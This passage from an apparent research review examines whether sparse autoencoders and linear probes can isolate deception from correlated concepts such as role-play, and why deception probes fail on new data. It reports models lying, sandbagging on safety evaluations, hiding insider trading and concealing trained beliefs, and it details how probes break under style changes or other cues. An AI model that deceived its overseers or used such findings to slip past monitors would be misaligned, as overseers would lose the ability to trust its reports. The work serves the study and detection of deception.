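These errors can occur even when training is stable. In the one-latent example the best direction is unique, so every successful run returns f₁ + 0.30f₂. A researcher who compared ten successful runs would find that they agree perfectly, even though the latent mixes lying with sycophancy.

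Absorption can make a dictionary easier to identify. In the true dictionary, the sycophancy latent never fires without the lying latent, which violates Nelson and colleagues' richness assumption. In the absorbed dictionary, the lying latent doesn't fire on sycophantic lies, so each latent fires without the other and the assumption can hold. If the remaining conditions also hold, the theorem guarantees that runs agree on the absorbed dictionary. This is possible because the assumptions are about the latents an SAE has learned, whether or not they match the true concepts.

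Nelson and colleagues accept that their conditions do not show that an SAE has recovered the true concepts, and their results on Pythia-160M support this. Allowing negative values made runs agree much more, but accuracy at predicting labelled concepts from a few latents barely changed, going from 0.909 to 0.906.

Disagreement between runs is more informative. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs give different accounts of a model's mechanism, at least one is wrong. This is a little too strong for individual latents. One run could have a single latent for lying while another has separate latents for ordinary and sycophantic lies, and both could describe the data accurately. Still, a researcher who finds a "deception" latent in only one of ten runs has good reason to doubt it.

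Changing the type of SAE is a harder test than changing the random seed, because runs of the same type share an assumption about how concepts are arranged and can all miss or blend the same concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type builds in such an assumption. An SAE whose latents fire above a threshold assumes that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. One that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents assumes that concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. They cite evidence that refusal violates the assumption of equal dimensions, because it involves several directions, including ones for role-play and hypothetical stories.

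## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

To check whether a probe or a latent has separated two concepts, researchers need data in which they know which concepts are present. They can generate text from rules that fix the concepts in every sentence, or build artificial activations from directions they choose, without a language model. In both cases, they can set how strongly the concepts are correlated and see at what level of correlation each method starts to fail.

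### Sentences with correlated concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

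They then varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training sentences from 0 to 1. The two stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a "science" probe that had partly learned to detect positive sentiment would do worse there. The activations came from two already trained models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so the experiment covers correlation only in the researcher's fitting data, not in the text the models learned from.

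The researchers compared logistic regression probes with several methods that don't use labels: standard SAEs, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents (Top-K), a design called SpADE that assumes less about how concepts are arranged, and Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder. Their main score was a version of the mean correlation coefficient that Joshi and colleagues had used. For each value, such as "past tense", they chose the best unit on the training sentences and measured its correlation with that value on the test sentences. They averaged these correlations within each concept, then across the four concepts.

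Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9, generally by a wide margin, although their scores began to fall above 0.5. The scores of shift autoencoders stayed level up to a correlation of 1 and were the best or close to the best among methods that don't use labels. Top-K SAEs also did well. A second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, gave much the same results, including a sharp drop in the probes' scores from 0.9 onwards. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for should use labels.

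The unlabelled methods scored well below 1 even without correlation. To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the latents together, and recorded how much each latent contributed. This gave four more scores:

- Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept. A latent that contributed equally to two of the four concepts would score 0.5.
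- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent.
- Informativeness is the accuracy of the classifiers.
- Explicitness is high if simple classifiers do as well as complex ones.

Every type of SAE did well on all of these except completeness. Most latents responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes generally needed about ten latents before their performance levelled off, even for concepts as simple as tense. A single "deception" latent could therefore respond only to deception and still miss much of what the SAE represents about it.

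Probes on the standard SAEs were still improving at 50 latents. Roughly 40–50% of these SAEs' latents were active on an average input, so their results are weak evidence about the much sparser SAEs that researchers normally use.

### Why the curve can stay flat at a correlation of 1

The guarantee in Joshi and colleagues' theorem requires each concept to change without the other in some pairs of texts. Mueller and colleagues' data met this requirement even at a correlation of 1, which is why the shift autoencoder's score didn't fall there. They tied only two values together, one from each concept, and left the rest free. Even if every science sentence is positive, one pair of sentences can differ only in domain (news and fantasy, both negative), and another only in sentiment (neutral and negative, both news).

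The strength of the correlation is also unclear. Mueller and colleagues describe oversampling positive sentences within science while keeping sentiment evenly mixed in the other domains. With four equally common domains, that procedure can't raise the correlation above 0.58, because a third of the sentences in the other domains are also positive. A correlation of 1 would also require removing the positive sentences from those domains.

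Mueller and colleagues go too far in saying that the theory predicts the flat curve. The theorem treats a concept as a single number that varies continuously, whereas domain is a choice among four categories. If "science" and "positive" count as concepts of their own, a complete tie means that they always change together, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

The curve could also stay flat despite some blending. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to science and to positive sentiment. On the uncorrelated test sentences, where a quarter are about science and a third are positive, its correlation would still be 0.68 with science and 0.74 with positive sentiment. A method whose scores are already well below 1 could blend the two values without an obvious drop in those scores.

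Examples of steered text suggest that other SAEs do blend concepts. With a Top-K SAE trained on uncorrelated sentences, steering Gemma towards science turned "Once upon a time" into a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the training data tied science to positive sentiment, the same procedure produced a story about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition. These are single examples, but Mueller and colleagues report that steering with SAEs trained on completely correlated data tended to change several concepts.

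### Steering the same latents

Because most latents responded to only one concept, the researchers expected steering to be selective. For each value, they took the latent that tracked it best, set it to five times its highest activity in the training data, and let the model continue from the altered activation. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every value changed.

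They define selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for SAEs trained at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

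A selectivity of 0.5 means that the side effects add up to twice the intended effect. There are seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is about a quarter as large as the intended one. The most selective latent in any of these settings scored 1.29, so its side effects added up to more than three-quarters of its intended effect.

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made no consistent difference, so correlation in the fitting data is probably not the main cause of these side effects. One possible cause is that the correlational scores test a latent's values, while steering uses its direction. In the first section's two-concept example, a unit's value matched role-play exactly, but its direction was role-play minus deception. Another possible cause is the strength of the push, which moved activations far outside their normal range.

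Another possibility is that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output, as Dana Arad and colleagues found in 2025. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the latents that had the largest estimated effect on the final-layer probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

They also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The match was almost perfect, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. This additivity helps a researcher predict what a combination of interventions will do, but it is no evidence that either latent affects only one concept. Effects add up in any linear system, however badly each direction blends the concepts, so the direction for role-play minus deception would pass this test too.

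### Artificial activations with 16,384 known directions

Researchers know the true labels of generated sentences, but not the true concept directions inside Pythia or Gemma. To know both, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did without a language model in *SynthSAEBench*. They chose 16,384 concept directions at random in a 768-dimensional space, then moved them slightly apart. On average, a direction's largest cosine similarity with any other is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion concepts would interfere with each other about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

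Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts that are present, usually about 34 of them. Some concepts occur in up to 40% of examples and others in as few as 0.05%. Two mechanisms make the concepts depend on each other:

- For correlation, each example gets 25 random factors that all the concepts share. Every concept has its own random weights on these factors. It is present if the weighted total, plus some noise of its own, exceeds a threshold that gives the concept roughly the intended frequency.
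- For hierarchy, 10,880 of the concepts form 128 trees. A concept lower in a tree can occur only if the one above it does, and concepts on the same branch exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal".

Lying and sycophantic agreement form a hierarchy of this kind.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. They used fewer latents than concepts, which encourages hedging, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than concepts too. They scored the directions by pairing latents with concepts one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarities. Like Mueller and colleagues, they call their score the mean correlation coefficient, but the two scores measure different things.

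They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations where the concept is present) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences where the latent activates).

| Method | Recovery of concepts | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Best of the SAEs on directions and detection, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs | In between, and almost equal to each other | In between |
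| Matching pursuit SAE | Poor on directions and detection | Best |
| Logistic regression probes | F1 of 0.974 | Not applicable |

Two widely used SAE designs are BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of examples, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold below which it stays at zero. A matching pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what the latents already chosen leave unexplained.

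When the researchers packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAE explained more of the variance but recovered the concepts less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activations. Nelson and colleagues' multi-step encoder also reconstructed well, but its results agreed poorly between runs.

The probes had 2 million labelled activations, and the researchers tested them on only the 4,096 most common concepts, so the comparison with the SAEs isn't entirely even. Still, the probes' scores show that a linear method could detect those concepts almost perfectly from the activations. The SAEs failed to separate out this information, even though every concept was linear by construction.

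Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the random correlations but kept everything else the same, including the hierarchy. As correlation increased, most SAEs explained more of the variance, detection became slightly worse, and the results for directions were mixed. The better reconstruction fits the earlier finding that SAEs reduce their error by blending correlated concepts.

The correlations in this test are weak, so the small effect doesn't show that the effect would also be small for pairs like deception and role-play, which have a correlation of 0.8 in the running example. At the standard setting, each weight has a typical size of 0.1. The correlation between two concepts' totals is a sum of 25 products of such weights, which typically comes to √25 × 0.1² = 0.05. The procedure shrinks the weights if they grow too large, so by the same calculation the typical correlation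 stays below 0.1 even at the strongest setting tested. Turning the totals into on/off concepts lowers it further. The hierarchy creates some much stronger dependencies, but the correlation test holds those constant.

SAEs can fail to recover concepts even when the concepts are uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial concepts that occurred independently. Three of the designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the concepts. A poor latent for deception therefore doesn't necessarily mean that deception is correlated with another concept.

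### Whether SAE benchmarks track the truth

On real models, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect benchmarks. One benchmark, spurious correlation removal, is meant to test whether an SAE separates correlated concepts. Researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men and all the others are women. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. If gender has its own latents, the probe should rely on profession once they are removed.

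Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this benchmark and several others from the SAEBench suite on the artificial activations, whose true directions are known. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and compared each benchmark's ranking of them with a ranking based on the true directions. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is complete reversal. In the second benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, the researcher finds the latents whose removal most damages a probe for one class and checks whether removing them damages probes for related classes less.

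| Benchmark | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Spurious correlation removal tended to give better SAEs lower scores when 500 latents were removed. Even with the usual 10 removed, a perfect SAE, built directly from the true concepts, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect SAE has only one latent for the unwanted concept, so removing ten also removes nine that represent other things.

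The value of 0.65 isn't stable either. Across three variants of the artificial data, the correlation among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, where the true concepts are unknown, when 500 latents were removed, SAEs that had trained for longer scored lower on both benchmarks. Chanin recommends using neither benchmark.

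Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, did better. Its rank correlation with the true quality of the directions was 0.49–0.87 when probes could use 16 latents. But for single concepts, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 while the true direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test barely distinguishes a mediocre SAE from a good one.

Sparse probing also doesn't test the latents' directions. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its directions among its latents, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but had an unrelated direction. Sparse probing accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, so a latent can pass this test and still be useless for steering. The score on spurious correlation removal fell from 0.21 to about zero. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents still reached 0.744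 on sparse probing.

These problems matter most when researchers compare similar SAEs. Chanin trained four close variants of one design, each with three random seeds, and on several benchmarks the top-scoring variant was different for every seed. The most reliable benchmark was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

### Probes and SAEs on 113 datasets

Those datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether SAEs help with a task that researchers need to do. Researchers know the labels but not the model's own concepts. The tasks range from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

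Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. Selecting latents this way has the same weakness as the difference in means. If most deceptive examples involve role-play, a latent that represents only role-play will be among those selected.

For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five kinds of ordinary probe, then the best of those five plus the SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or when one class was rare. When labels were randomly corrupted, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes in a direct comparison.

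Testing probes on data that differs from their training data is closer to the problem of correlated concepts, because a probe that has learned a correlated concept instead of the intended one should fail when the correlated concept is absent. Kantamneni and colleagues ran such tests on eight datasets. In some they translated the test examples into another language, and in others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

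One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on English and not at all on French. It had combined a topic with a language, but its label would have seemed correct to anyone who checked only English examples.

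They also asked a language model to rank the selected latents by relevance, based on their descriptions, and dropped those that looked spurious, such as one for scientific equipment in the "living room" task. This raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the change had lowered it. The main problem was that the relevant latents were narrower than their descriptions, and removing irrelevant ones can't fix that.

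SAEs did help find flaws in data. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe trained on this dataset could score well without detecting anything about authorship. The researchers found the same flaw with ordinary logistic regression by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. SAEs make this inspection more convenient, partly because tools for browsing latents already exist.

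Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is an imperfect test of SAEs, because even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might have only a small advantage over a good linear probe. Losing to a probe therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has the wrong latents. The French example is more direct evidence because the latent itself failed.

### What is missing for deception

A grammar determines whether each sentence in Mueller and colleagues' data is in the past tense, but no comparable rule can make a model deceptive. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true and why it produced the statement, and researchers have to infer both. They usually label lies by a substitute, such as whether the model was instructed to lie or whether the statement contradicts its normal answer. If the substitute is correlated with role-play, the training and test labels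 share the same error, and a probe that detects role-play instead of deception can get a perfect score.

The true direction, if there is one, is also unknown, so no one can compute a direction score for a "deception" latent or compare the latent with a perfect SAE. Artificial data can't solve this problem, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose how many concepts to include and how strongly to correlate them without knowing either number for a real model.

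The uncorrelated test set may also not carry over to other concepts. The grammar can produce positive and negative sentences in every domain and tense, but for lying and sycophantic agreement, one combination is impossible by definition. For pairs such as deception and role-play, all the combinations are possible, but a balanced test set still depends on labelling both concepts correctly.

Tense and sentiment are properties of text the model reads, and another reader could check them, whereas deception is something the model does. A method's failure on these easier concepts is therefore stronger evidence about how it will handle deception than its success is. If an SAE blends artificial concepts that are linear by construction, we have little reason to trust it to isolate deception. But a probe that separates science from positive sentiment at a correlation of 0.5 may still fail to separate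 lying from role-play at the same correlation, because the model may represent those two with much more similar directions.

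## Deception probes tested on data they were not trained on

A deception probe is most useful if it detects kinds of deception missing from its training data, because nobody can collect labelled examples of every deception a model might attempt. Most studies of this problem start from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on simple examples and tested them on situations in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

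One of their two training sets consisted of the role-play scenes from the first section. The other, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), used pairs of instructions. In each pair, one instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the same factual statement as the model's response to both. They left out the activations for the last five tokens, so the probe got those for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that would make the sentence true or false.

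The honest and deceptive examples in this set therefore differ only in the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes learn the intention to deceive. But in every deceptive example, the conversation also mentions deception and the model is playing a dishonest part, so the probe could also have learned either of these. Two results that Natarajan and colleagues report suggest that it did. The original probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and Avi Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

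### Weaker results on other lies

The first correction is to the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented the instruction-pair probe in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. With a threshold set on whole responses, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%. The AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on a threshold.

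Results on other datasets were worse. Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains honest and deceptive responses from six scenarios, including lies by models prompted to lie and by models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the instruction-pair probe had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged, so guessing scores about 0.5.

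When a deception probe scores poorly on models trained to lie, the result is hard to interpret because those models might not be lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

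The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of the 13 models reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The table gives median results for three detectors that do not read this reasoning. The follow-up probe reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" The third detector is a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions.

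| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Much of the instruction-pair probe's drop in performance comes from its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but the threshold no longer fell between the two groups.

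In a control on the hidden-gender behaviour, the original models received the instructions in a prompt instead of being trained on them. The instruction-pair probe still scored near chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained models.

A change of writing style alone can make a deception probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but this fell sharply when the style changed. Probes trained on a variety of styles had a mean AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on styles they had not seen.

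### Rankings that turn upside down

In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI competed with 18 other teams in a month-long contest to detect lies by models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, mostly difference-in-means probes. Many did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on the contest's own data.

After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a much broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but scored deceptive examples significantly lower than honest ones on at least one. The group's final contest entry had a mean AUROC of 0.945 with access to the models' internals and 0.926 without. The entry used a probe only when a transcript involved tools and contained no factual claims to check.

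An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5. It means the probe usually scores honest examples higher than deceptive ones, so it must be responding to something more common in the honest ones.

In the running example of deception and role-play, suppose role-play moves the activations twice as far as deception does, with the same noise as before (s = 0.09). The difference-in-means probe is then u + 1.6v. Its weight on deception stays fixed, but its AUROC is 0.97 on the original mixture, 0.89 on new data in which role-play is always present, and 0.003 on new data in which every example has exactly one of deception and role-play.

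Von Klinski and colleagues looked for concepts that have this effect on real probes. Besides placing true and false answers under the same character's prompt, they built three test sets in which truth runs against another concept:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt contains a series of quiz rounds in which false answers earn points. The model then finds a false answer more likely than a true one.
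- In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt leaves open whether the answer should agree with that belief.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

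| Training data of the probe | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenes | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, with conflicting instructions | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

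All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. This makes sense because chat models learn to be honest and to follow instructions at the same time, so a probe trained on their ordinary behaviour can rely on either honesty or instruction-following.

The last two rows come close to a controlled experiment. Von Klinski and colleagues took training data much like that of the probe in the fourth row and added questions about chemical symbols, with an instruction always to give the wrong answer. In these examples, giving the true answer means disobeying the instruction, and the true answer is also unlikely. The perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to remove these cues. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 under a character's prompt is better evidence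 because the training data contained no characters. So correlated concepts cause part of the failure, and better data can remove that part.

On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under a character's prompt. Some other cue, which nobody has identified, must be reversing its ranking.

Cues like these can also make a detector look better than it is. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B gives the same reply to a trivia question, that it doesn't know the answer. In half of them it does know. Three other language models, acting as judges, told the two halves apart with AUROCs of 0.66–0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge of the answer as a guide to what Gemma knew. A detector can therefore do well on this test by estimating how hard the question is.

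### What else could explain failed transfer

Correlated concepts are one of several possible reasons a probe might fail on new data, and what is likely to help depends on the reason.

| Possible reason | What would help |
|---|---|
| The probe responds to a correlated concept | Training examples in which that concept varies separately from deception |
| Deception is really several concepts | Examples of each kind, or a separate probe for each |
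| Many labels are wrong | Better labels |
| The model represents different lies in unrelated ways | More examples of familiar lies would not help with a new kind |

Wrong labels are common. In the Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings where models have some reason to lie. They counted a response as a candidate lie if it contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information and changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model judges its own earlier answers more leniently.

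Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than training activation probes. They used half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, hardly better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help.

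Random labelling errors can't easily explain this gap, since they would also have lowered the score on familiar lie types. They also can't explain an inverted ranking, because they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. Systematic errors can explain both, but only if the labels track another correlated concept, such as agreement instead of sycophantic lying.

The pattern of transfer supports this reading. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to handle ASCII text worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, which is also a way of feigning inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, in which case training could not teach it to report the lie. This would limit self-reports but not necessarily probes, so the study is only indirect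 evidence about activations.

### Several kinds of deception, or several cues

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is too varied for a single probe. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and measured how much of the variation in performance each explained. The instructions explained 70.6%, and the layer, the next most important factor, explained 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

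This result follows partly from the design. The two classes differ only in the instruction, and the probe's input stops before the end of the fact, so the probe has little besides the instruction to learn from. Rewording the instruction changes the kind of deception it describes, but also changes every incidental cue in the prompt.

They next wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the default instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on a set of lies that models told under pressure about facts they knew. The default probe scored 0.374 on this set, meaning it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than the lies, while a probe from instructions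 about being dishonest under pressure scored 0.697.

The average of 0.797 overestimates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers used the test results to choose each winner. On synthetic data, matched probes often beat the default even when the researchers chose them in advance. But this experiment can't show whether a matched probe does better because it detects the right kind of deception or because its instructions share other features with the test data.

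Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so for those nine the activations contain enough information to predict the labels. These scores don't show whether the probes have anything in common.

### Whether different lies share a representation

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. However, the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each of them as the best specialised probe.

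Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that a single dataset doesn't reveal it. They are right that failed transfer doesn't rule out such a direction, but joint training could succeed even if the model had no single concept of lying. If factual lies moved the activations along one direction and sycophantic lies along a perpendicular one, a probe along the sum of the two would detect both. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility.

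Results for Gemma 3 suggest that the model represents deception along several directions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while probes that could use five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

Another result in Ying and colleagues sounds more informative than it is. They measure how similar two probes are and find that this similarity predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. For probes with weights a and b, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, the similarity is

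aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The similarity between the two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. One of them already classifies that kind of data almost perfectly, so the finding is close to a restatement of the fact that a probe transfers well if its scores agree with the right answers. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on the new kind of data, so researchers can't use it to predict in advance whether a probe will transfer.

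Their comparison of models before and after chat training is stronger evidence that sycophantic lies are different inside the model. Probes trained on the other types of statement, except ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version. The smaller Llama models showed the same pattern.

The definition of a lie can also reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. In one of their datasets, the model is instructed to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements are labelled as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as we would expect from a probe that had learned to recognise truth but with the labels reversed.

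Some lies seem to share part of their representation. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where Llama 3.1 70B deceived because a prompt told it to with cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

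Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. In the reverse direction, the best balanced accuracy was 0.89. But when a classifier trained on instructed deception also had to name the type of deception, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The prompts in both settings state the true fact, so the probes could work across settings partly because they detect departures from the prompt rather than deception.

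*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on a Qwen model also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which are from other model families, and across other languages and ways of eliciting lies. The result held when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones. However, the honest and lying answers came from different prompts, so the probe may be detecting a similar response across models to being asked to lie. This would fit the good transfer among prompted lies and the poor results on lies that come from training.

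### Information that the training data do not select

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) comes closest to testing identifiability on realistic data. Yoo and Skapars wanted to detect sandbagging and two kinds of lie about insider trading with a probe whose weights came only from the role-play scenes. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 231 of these scenes, 172 deceptive and 59 honest, and found the first 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

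A probe on the full activations did this poorly, so they used the new data to choose which components the probe could use. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new lies, but always fitted the weights on role-play. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and they scored the resulting probe on examples not used in the search. The table leaves out the second insider-trading task, denying earlier misconduct, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

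| Probe | Reporting on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The information needed to detect the new lies is therefore present in these 100 components, and the role-play data is enough to set the weights once someone has picked the right components. But the role-play data can't be used to pick them, since choosing the components to which the role-play probe gave the most weight worked no better than using the full activations. This is a failure of identifiability, because many directions separate the 231 scenes and the role-play labels don't single out one that also works on other data.

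The result does not show that deception has a single subspace. The choice of components depends heavily on the labels from the new data, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components out of 100. The chosen components also differ from task to task. Yoo and Skapars list 13, 7 and 15 components for the three tasks. Only five components appear on two lists, and none appear on all three. Random lists of the same lengths would share about four. This suggests that each kind of lie overlaps with role-play deception differently, although the lists could understate the agreement if different tasks selected different but correlated components.

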